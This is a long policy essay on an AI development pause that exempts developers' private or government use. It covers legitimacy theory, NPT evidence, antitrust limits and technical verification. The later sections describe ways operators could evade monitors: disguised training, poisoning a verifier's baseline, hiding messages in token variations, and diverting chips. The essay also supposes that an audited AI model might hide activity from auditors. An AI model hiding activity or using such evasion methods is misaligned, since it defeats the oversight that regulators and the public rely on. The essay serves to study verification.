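In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), the lawyer Thomas Franck asked why powerful states mostly obey international rules when no police force can make them. He answered that a rule exerts a "pull toward compliance" if states believe it was made and operates through a proper process. The pull is stronger when the rule is clear, carries recognised marks of authority, applies consistently to similar cases and fits the wider system of international law.

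The main danger of an exemption is that it may treat like cases differently. Franck argues that states can tolerate a distinction if it follows from a principle that applies to everyone. A rule letting anyone run a withheld model for safety tests under inspection would meet that condition, but one letting anyone who finished training before 15 June do as they like would not. The second rule closely resembles the NPT's cut-off date.

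The psychologist Tom Tyler tested a similar idea on individuals. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and what they thought of the police and courts. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported obeying more, even after he allowed for their fear of getting caught. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether they had been treated fairly, not only on whether they got the result they wanted. But Tyler relied on people's own reports, and individuals who obey everyday laws don't risk falling behind a rival state, as a government that pauses AI might.

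The rival view is that states comply when it serves their security. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high rates of compliance often show only that governments sign treaties requiring little more than they would have done anyway. A government that thinks this way will accept unequal terms if it fears its neighbour's bomb more than it resents America's. It will also break equal terms if it believes its survival is at stake. It may still complain about fairness, as India did in 1968, because complaining is an easy way to bargain.

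### Did an unequal treaty restrain its members?

The NPT is the best available test, because its exemption is large and permanent. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews 13 statistical studies. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

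All these studies face the problem that countries choose whether to join. A country that never wanted the bomb loses nothing by signing, so members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty did nothing. Other countries may have wanted the bomb, joined under pressure from allies, and then found that inspections hindered them. The records look the same in both cases, and a government that secretly wants the bomb has every reason to deny it.

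Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then paired cases that looked very similar, except that one country belonged to the treaty and the other didn't. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. If those rates held constant, about half the non-members would pursue nuclear weapons within ten years, compared with 11% of members.

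The matching can't account for wishes that governments hid. Researchers also disagree about when some secret programmes began, and with so few cases, reclassifying one or two can change a result. Still, Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Their study is the strongest statistical evidence that the treaty worked, but it is not proof.

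The study does not measure how much harm the exemption did. Every member in the sample lived under the same unequal terms, so there is no fairer NPT to compare with the real one, and a fairer treaty might have done better or never existed. The finding still counts against the simple claim that a rule fails if its makers exempt themselves. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a companion piece, starts its explanation with inspections, which let members see what others are doing and make cheating riskier. An AI pause without comparable inspections would have the NPT's unfairness but lack one of its main strengths.

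### Does restraint by the powerful encourage restraint by others?

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, examined the exemption more directly by asking whether steps towards disarmament by the nuclear powers make other countries more willing to support nonproliferation. He compared the possible causal routes for and against such a link, so his study can show which arguments are sound but not how large the effect is.

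Knopf summarised the results in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*. A nuclear power's behaviour could provoke another country into building a bomb, and could also discourage countries that don't want one from helping to enforce the treaty. Knopf considered five influences: security, bargaining within the treaty, norms, domestic politics and psychology. The strongest reason to expect a link between the nuclear powers' behaviour and that of other countries combined norms with psychology. The nuclear powers were asking others to accept tougher inspections and limits on making nuclear fuel when they had not kept their own side of the bargain, and people who feel cheated may refuse to cooperate even when cooperating would benefit them.

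Some critics reply that proliferation depends on regional rivalries, so American or Russian disarmament is irrelevant. Knopf points out that the regional rival may itself be a recognised nuclear power, as China is for India. Others fear that American cuts would increase proliferation by making allies doubt American protection and want their own bombs. Knopf takes this seriously, but notes that allies judge that protection more by their relationship with Washington than by the number of warheads. He concludes that a visible commitment to disarmament would help on balance, though the effect would probably be modest.

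In 2009, a bipartisan US commission doubted that unilateral American nuclear cuts would have "any positive impact on countries like North Korea and Iran" (quoted in Reif 2013). But it warned that other nations might show less restraint, or stop supporting nonproliferation, if the nuclear powers took no further steps.

If AI is similar, exemptions would mainly reduce cooperation from third countries. A government determined to build a frontier model would probably try no matter what Washington did with its own. But a pause would also need help from the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and from Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. These governments could comply fully with the agreement and still decline to inspect a suspicious buyer. Knopf also found that non-nuclear states care more about signs that the nuclear powers mean to give up their weapons eventually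 than about the size of the cuts. Setting a date to end private use might therefore win more support than reducing it slightly now.

### When does it pay to comply?

A simple calculation shows how an exemption might affect a party that has only its own interests in mind. Let *g* be what it gains by cheating, *p* the chance that others detect this, and *L* what it loses if the deal then ends. Let *e* be the handicap it suffers from rivals' permitted private use, and suppose for now that cheating would remove that handicap. A party that complies gets −*e*. A party that cheats can expect *g* − *p* × *L*. Complying is at least as good when:

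*p* × *L* ≥ *g* + *e*

The units and values below are invented, and only the comparisons matter.

| Situation | *g* | *e* | *L* | Lowest *p* at which it complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an exemption | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Exemption lowers the value of the deal only | 2 | 0 | 7 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Exemption creates a handicap only | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Exemption does both | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
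| Exemption makes a collapse more frightening | 2 | 3 | 15 | 5/15 = 0.33 |

Without an exemption, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. An exemption that creates a handicap of 3 and cuts *L* to 7 would raise the required chance to about 71%, mostly because of the handicap. With that handicap, even certain detection would not be enough if *L* fell below 5.

The fall in *L* is the weakest assumption. It makes sense if the handicap disappears when the deal ends, because the party then loses a deal worth 10 but escapes a burden worth 3. This could be roughly right early in a pause. But suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, spends a year designing its successor while a treaty forbids anyone to train one. As soon as the treaty collapses, Heron's developer can start training with far better methods than its rivals. The rivals then have more to fear from a collapse than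 they did at the start, so *L* rises, as in the last row.

An exemption could also raise *L* if its holders offered something in return. For example, NATO members that gave up the idea of building their own nuclear weapons would lose a lot if they lost American protection.

So an exemption doesn't always lower *L*, and it can even frighten a weaker party into obeying a rule it considers wrong. A government that foresaw this would have good reason to refuse to sign, or to leave before the lead became too large.

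The condition also overstates the temptation for countries that are far behind. If secretly training a model would remove only a third of the handicap, the calculation should include only that third, and with *L* at 7 the required chance of detection falls from 0.71 to 3/7, or 0.43. A country with no frontier developer has little to gain from cheating, even if it strongly dislikes the terms. The strongest reason to cheat belongs to whoever is close behind the leader, because one secret training run might let them catch up. If Washington wrote the pause, that would usually be China or the second-placed laboratory.

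Franck and Tyler would add a term to the left-hand side for a party's reluctance to break a rule it thinks is right. If that reluctance were worth 1, a party under equal terms would comply at a detection chance of only 0.1. On the security view the reluctance is worth nothing, so an exemption could not reduce it. On Knopf's argument, an exemption could also weaken compliance in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's conscience. If resentful third countries stop helping inspectors, the actual chance of detection falls as the chance needed for compliance rises.

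An exempt party has less reason to cheat and more to lose if the deal ends. That is the best argument for exemptions, because the holders of the strongest models might not sign without an exemption.

### The charge of regulatory capture

People have little reason to think a pause legitimate if they suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Anthropic's call in June for a pause option gave them ample grounds for suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had filed confidentially to go public three days before the call, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. Five days after the call, Anthropic released Fable 5.

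David Sacks argued that Anthropic compared AI to nuclear weapons, while continuing to build it, in order to suppress cheaper open-source rivals. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market in its favour or gain time for its own development. Sam Altman had accused the company of "fear-based marketing", although he later endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay on pacing. The suspicion continued after the essay came out, and four days later Albergotti (2026) gave the commercial explanation in his headline, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*.

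Amodei writes that Anthropic has always warned about risks and supported regulation, even when accused of hype or regulatory capture. The blogger Scott Alexander defends the laboratories more fully in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), noting that many of their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

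The critics have interests too. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups opposed to regulation have been promoting the claim that safety warnings are a ploy to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

Alexander's evidence is a good answer to the accusation that companies invented the danger, but it doesn't settle whether a particular rule would favour them. An executive who sincerely fears AI can still prefer a rule that keeps the company's own models running. The terms of a proposal are better evidence of whether it favours a company than the proposer's motives. Amodei's November plan, as Lifland quotes it, would let the government block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases. A company seeking only to shut out smaller rivals would be unlikely to propose that. However, Anthropic's own 14-day wait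 is far shorter than the one he wants the law to require.

Polls show that many people distrust both AI companies and the governments that would regulate them. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Pew also surveyed people in 25 countries that year. In the median country, 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. The surveys came before the events of 2026 and did not cover pauses or exemptions. They do suggest that a rule would start with weak public support if it relied on people trusting both a laboratory and its government with a withheld model.

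### How the exemption looks from China

The Fudan analysis is the clearest Chinese response to a company calling for a pause while its own government uses the model it is withholding. Its five authors work at a governance research centre in Shanghai and do not speak for the Chinese government. Besides the NSA's reported use of Mythos, they cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the agency use it and design offensive cyber operations. If the report is right, the NSA's use went well beyond the defensive work Anthropic described in its system card. The authors conclude that this contradiction "reduces the persuasive authority of the proposal".

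Fudan University's researchers also examine Anthropic's two limits on military use, which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. They observe that these limits mainly protect people in the United States and leave most foreign military and intelligence work untouched, which is unlikely to reassure a reader in Shanghai.

But they would probably doubt the pause even if the NSA gave up Mythos. They think laboratories could keep training in secret, models would change faster than diplomats could negotiate, and no major state wants to restrict itself. IGP (2026), the American policy group that disputed Anthropic's June statement, shares many of these doubts. It expects the United States, China, Russia and others to distrust one another, resist inspection and have strong reasons to defect, and it sees no way to enforce a pause against a large state that refuses. On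 this view, ending the exemption would not resolve the larger objections to a pause.

China's official position is hard to reconcile with a permanent exemption. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, calls for all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. China gave up nothing by saying this, and a security-minded government might drop the position for a good enough deal. If it did not, an American exemption would give Beijing the same public reason to refuse that the NPT gave India.

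### Can rival companies legally agree to hold back?

Laboratories might try to answer the charge of self-interest by all accepting the same limits, but in the United States such an agreement could be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm. They condemn a few types without hearing any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example.

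The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models.

| Form of the pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
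| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor | More defensible than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| The companies sign an agreement with each other | High; a court might condemn it outright |
| A law requires them to stop | Largely disappears |

Safety might not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court refused to accept that competition was the problem. A judge might be more flexible about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought the product. But a company would have to weigh that chance against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

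Antitrust law therefore conflicts with the compliance condition. Notification, verification and penalties make cheating easier to detect and punish, but they would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. Continued private use could strengthen the case against them. If the companies withheld new models from customers while using them to develop their own products, a judge might well see the pause as a restriction of supply presented as a safety measure. A pause that also stopped their own use would cost them more and be easier to defend as sincere.

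Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require the pause, but he considers this unlikely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could act sooner by issuing new guidelines that explain when a pause would get a full hearing on its merits.

### Should one laboratory stop first?

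A company can avoid antitrust trouble by stopping alone, and in November 2026 several prominent writers on AI risk argued about whether it should. Alexander (2026) started the argument on 31 October with *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies and countries must stop even if others continue. He prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but wants Plan C as a fallback. Under Plan C, the careful companies would get as far ahead as possible and then pause together for the length of their joint lead. They would spend that time on alignment research with models just short of superintelligence, and release a superintelligence just before less careful rivals caught up.

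Plan C depends on companies privately using the most powerful models ever built. Outsiders would have to believe that this use was making AI safer, even though the companies could also be using the models to extend their lead.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, does not think others should be asked to hold that belief. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that Plan C amounts to openly racing to win, since both rest on the idea that "we are the good guys" and must get there first. He judges a principle by whether the world would be better if everyone followed it. A Chinese laboratory could adopt Plan C word for word and would have as much right to be believed.

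Alexander replied that a mutual pause had always been his first choice. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him making a comparison with nuclear weapons. Alexander would like everyone to disarm together, but thinks no country should give up its bombs while its enemies keep theirs. The analogy supports keeping what one already has better than it supports Plan C, because a country can deter an attack with an old arsenal, while a laboratory has to keep building to stay ahead. Pace offers his own analogy, in which a country stockpiles enough bombs to threaten human extinction so that a worse country cannot do it first. He asks whether a third government should reward that country or punish it along with the worse one.

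In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the two sides are closer than they sound. He accepts that a global pause may well fail and that somebody should prepare for that failure, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he expects that moderate calls to stop will help even Plan C.

Much of the dispute is about whether an offer is believable if it requires no sacrifice. An insincere company could also say, as Anthropic has, that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did the same, since nothing happens until rivals accept. Stopping first requires a sacrifice, so it is better evidence of sincerity. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer waiting period unless his rivals do too. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models lead to disaster, a 14-day wait for each would delay it by 84 days.

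Alexander worries that a company that stops hands the lead to someone worse. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a version that limits this loss. One laboratory would stop its frontier training runs, invite others to follow, and resume if they didn't. Lifland also wants a conditional pause, but a national one, which would "signal seriousness to China". Development would resume only if China seemed determined to race. If Heron's developer stopped for 60 days and nobody joined, it would lose roughly two months. Rivals that wanted the pause to continue would have to stop too, which gives them a reason to cooperate that an unconditional stop does not.

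A company that promises to pause if others do must still judge whether they have. Irving concedes that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what competitors are doing, so a conditional promise may be no easier to get than an unconditional one.

His plan also leaves the company's models in use, because staff would move to alignment and product work. He describes a looser form, which halts only frontier training, and a stricter one, which also halts small-scale capabilities research. Under the looser form, Heron could spend all 60 days improving the next model's design and might give up very little. Only under the stricter form would the company give up enough to convince a suspicious rival, provided that the rival could tell which form it had chosen.

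## Could outsiders detect private use during a pause?

A strict pause like the one Irving describes would reassure a rival only if the rival could check it. Outsiders could try to find large data centres, then tell whether the chips inside are training a model or running one, whether a running model serves customers or staff, and whether the staff are using it for AI research. Each task is harder than the one before. Researchers have good results on the first two, though mostly from single chips and simulations. Detecting private use depends on the last two, which require trustworthy records or people inside the company.

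| What outsiders want to know | Evidence | Methods in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Cooling equipment, power demand, chip sales | Work for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Are the chips training a model or running one? | Patterns in power use, traffic between chips | Tested on one to eight chips; simulated for whole sites |
| Is the model serving customers or staff? | Accounts, payments, network traffic | Some parts tested, but no complete system |
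| Are staff using it for AI research? | Prompts, code, experiment logs | Somebody has to read the evidence and judge |

### Finding the chips

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that removing this heat takes cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. It cites a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

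Satellite images also help check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with company announcements for sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and found inconsistencies.

With a chip register, the manufacturer records each new chip, every later owner reports its location, and inspectors compare the register with the chips they find. This is practical for new chips because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones. Older chips are harder to locate. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but matched only 15% of the total to particular sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately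 hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Private use can be much smaller than that. One copy of the invented Heron needs 63 H100s and could run in the container. Scher and colleagues' 16-chip limit would make an unmonitored container illegal, but it wouldn't make the container easier to find.

The leading laboratories have less need to hide a datacenter, because outsiders who know where it is still can't see what it is used for. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it".

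### Telling training from running a model

A chip runs a model by calculating forward from the input to the answer. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the weights should change, and an update that changes them. On a single chip, the update causes a brief, deep dip in power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second.

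Four studies test whether a verifier could recognise these patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the chip's own readings of its power, temperature and memory use, which an operator could fake unless the chip had tamper-resistant hardware. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead uses a probe clamped around the chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) combines a similar probe with software trained only on permitted work, which flags everything else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter for a whole data centre.

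| Study | Tested on | Overall result | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine kinds of chip, up to eight at once | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught in the hardest case; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 chip and a small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes caught, typically within 3 seconds |
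| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% caught, 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught within a day |

Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. With the most effective disguise in the data centre study, small-scale training needed roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same result.

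However, Kimpson's method is vulnerable because the verifier must first record permitted work, and the operator can secretly run some training during the recording. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 of permitted work cut detection of one kind of hidden training from 100% to zero, and no alarm revealed the added training. False alarms would also increase with the number of chips. If every chip produced one every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, so a verifier would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating.

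Limits on the links between chips would make large-scale training impractical, so inspectors would have less need to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also describe a looser version with an adjustable cap on the number of linked chips or their total bandwidth. If several groups tried to train Heron together and had to exchange 5 terabytes of updates at each step, each exchange would take 11 hours over a link of one gigabit a second. The same link could easily carry text for thousands of users.

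Limits on link speed can help enforce a training halt, but they don't prevent private use. A group of 128 H100s could hold two copies of Heron, and staff could use both all day over the slow link. Power meters have the same limitation. If a laboratory ran Heron around the clock to design its successor, the meter readings would correctly show that it was running a model rather than training one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training a model and running it could become harder to tell apart as developers use more computation to run and adapt models. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

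### Telling customers from staff

Heron does the same kind of calculation for a bank as for one of its developer's engineers. A verifier therefore needs to know who sent each request and who received the answer, which requires records that the operator can't secretly change.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes a way to get them:

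1. Devices called network taps copy all traffic on the cables between the computers and the outside world. They turn it into hashes, short codes that match the original data but do not reveal it.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data, along with a list of what each part contains.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching data into a sealed computing environment on its own site.
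4. Each side's computers check the data against the hashes, run the declared model again and compare its answer with the recorded one.
5. Software checks whether the use was allowed, and only an agreed verdict leaves the site.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built the whole system, but researchers have tested the re-running step. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses words at random and because chips round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, fixed the random choices in advance and found that more than 98% of tokens then matched. With about 300 tokens, they could almost always tell whether a provider had secretly used a compressed version of the model. A verifier can therefore check which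 model produced an answer, but this check doesn't identify who asked the question.

The taps are less advanced. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues published a design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), but it still needs testing on real hardware. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

The researchers worry most that an operator could hide messages in the small variations between valid answers. Each token could carry about 0.1 bits, which in a busy cluster of 200,000 chips adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the chips' calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of this hidden capacity.

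MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that verifiers can tolerate very small leaks. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But private use may produce valuable text that is much shorter, such as a 30-kilobyte description of a better training method, which would leak in under a minute at the same speed. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that verifiers would also need to check how the operator uses the chips inside.

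### An operator diverts 5% of its chips

Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s promises to use them only for customers, then secretly uses 5,000 to run Heron for its own researchers. At a fifth of their top speed, those 5,000 chips would produce about 8.6 billion tokens a day. The 36-hour research run that Parekh described used 31 million tokens, so the diverted chips could support about 400 such runs at once.

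An inspector counting chips would find all 100,000 in place, with the right serial numbers. Power meters would show that they were running a model, as the operator had declared. A workload audit might detect the diversion that these checks miss, depending on how the operator hid it.

| How the operator records the work | What re-running samples shows | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| As invented customer jobs | Some recorded answers don't match | Nothing, if the auditor checks enough samples |
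| As real jobs, with staff posing as customers | Everything matches | Payments, account owners and the destination of the answers |
| Not at all | Nothing, because there is no record to sample | A total of chip-hours accurate to well within 5% |

Invented jobs are the easiest to catch. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. If 5% of the records are false, 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding one, and 90 checks have a 99% chance. The auditor could easily check far more than that.

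If the operator keeps no record of private use, the auditor has to look for chip time that is unaccounted for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes compute accounting, in which an operator proves what it ran and shows that this work adds up to its chips' full capacity. Here the chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and the operator would be unable to account for 120,000 of them.

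The operator might blame the missing chip-hours on breakdowns. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's experience of training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or 48 a day at this site. Even if each failure stopped an eight-chip server for a full day, breakdowns would account for only about 9,200 of the missing chip-hours each day.

An operator could hide private use more plausibly by blaming slow software. If it claims that customers' jobs took about 5% longer than they really did, the totals match. To detect this, the auditor would need to estimate how fast the jobs should have run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists that estimate among the open research problems.

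Private use would be hardest to detect if staff posed as customers, because every technical record could be accurate. The operator might set up a contractor, sell it access to Heron and buy back the results. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* identifies a similar loophole, in which an outside company generates training data with a laboratory's model and returns the data to the laboratory. To catch such arrangements, an auditor would have to examine contracts and payments as well as computation.

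### Telling AI research from other internal work

An auditor who knows that staff are using Heron still has to establish what they are using it for. The best evidence is in the prompts, the code Heron changes and the experiments it starts. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research "with some iteration", but it gives no error rate. It is more pessimistic about separating safety research from capabilities research. Companies know much more about their research than a regulator does, and most projects probably involve both safety and capabilities.

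The diverted chips would also produce far more text than people could read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through roughly 160,000 tokens, so six people would read about one in every 9,000 tokens produced.

AI models could do most of this reading, and a laboratory might prefer them because the auditor can erase their memory afterwards. But the auditor would need a model that the laboratory could not influence. If the auditor relied on Heron, and Heron was hiding something or its developer had trained it to overlook certain work, a clean report would be weak evidence.

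### Whistleblowers and spies

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A party to the agreement could probably evade the technical methods until researchers solve several hard problems, but governments could start using the human ones fairly soon.

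Whistleblowers can reveal things that a power meter can't measure, such as why a team was using the model. Whether anyone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only ten know, it is about 10%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real colleagues influence one another. AI could make reporting less likely, because a few researchers with thousands of copies of Heron could do work that once needed a large department.

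Interviews can expose inconsistent stories, though some people lie well. The AI Futures Project suggests that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how American companies divide their computing power, if the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating. The project would still prefer auditors inside the companies.

Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission to gather evidence, which makes them especially useful against a foreign government. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing a source, and other countries must then decide whether to believe it. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning about acting on ambiguous signs. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm, since a failed match could result from cheating, a software bug or a broken chip.

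### Can embedded evaluators see a breach?

Embedded evaluators are probably the best check on private use for now. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and wants them to examine training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four assessors include Transluce, a nonprofit that develops tools for understanding AI, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

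| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff; other evaluators get less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

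METR's staff at Anthropic would probably notice if most employees were using a model the company had promised not to use. A small secret project would be harder to spot, because ordinary employees don't see everything either. At OpenAI, a breach could fall outside all four agreed scopes. Neither arrangement would reveal a copy of the model running in somebody else's data centre.

An evaluator who found a breach might also have trouble proving it to outsiders. After Anthropic redacted parts of the October assessment, METR could still publish its conclusion, but readers had to trust METR about much of the reasoning. American regulators might accept that, but the Chinese government would have much less reason to trust METR when deciding whether to keep its own laboratories paused.

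### When inspection reveals too much

Rival governments rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that they help its rival attack. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions, so both sides keep arming even though they would prefer a deal. In Iraq, one of the paper's main cases, inspectors looking for banned weapons in the 1990s could also learn things that would help the United States attack Saddam Hussein's government.

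This problem is especially bad for AI laboratories, because an inspector who reads enough to rule out forbidden research may also see the laboratory's best ideas. A laboratory can't undo the disclosure of a training method the way a government can move a missile after an inspector learns its location.

Cankaya's sealed environment is meant to avoid this conflict by releasing a verdict and keeping the data inside, but both sides would still have to trust the equipment. Nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic devices that rival countries could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple ones. Cankaya therefore proposes that each side bring its own computers and compare the results, using optical parts simple enough for both to inspect. This approach is sensible, but it needs hostile testing before a government relies on it for its security.

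Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that a technology is harder to control when inspectors can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and when the armed forces and the civilian economy both rely on it deeply. Cooperation is hardest when both are true, because inspectors then have to look closely, and doing so exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

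Heron's weights could be used to review a hospital's software or to search an enemy's network for flaws, perhaps in the same data centre on the same afternoon. Outsiders would learn little about either job by counting chips, but reading the prompts could expose patients' records and military plans.

### Inside a classified site

The evidence an intelligence agency leaves when it uses Heron depends on where the model runs. If the agency connects to the developer's servers, an auditor could at least measure how much computation goes to a government customer, though an auditor without security clearance might learn nothing more. If the agency has its own copy of the weights, the developer's records of use end on the day it hands over that copy. The agency could then run Heron on computers in a container on a military base, and satellite images would show nothing unusual.

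A government could send its own cleared inspectors and have them report to the legislature. This might be enough to enforce a domestic rule, but a rival state would have little reason to believe their findings. Staff who disclosed a breach outside approved channels could go to prison, so whistleblowers would be a weaker check than at a company.

Foreign inspectors would be much harder to accept. Under Cankaya's design, each side relies on equipment it has made itself, so China could verify the NSA's use of AI only if the agency let Chinese-made taps read the traffic on its cables. The hashes are supposed to protect the agency's secrets, but few intelligence chiefs would risk relying on them. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for refusing, since the United States lets international inspectors visit many of its civilian nuclear sites but has kept the right to exclude activities of direct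 national security significance.

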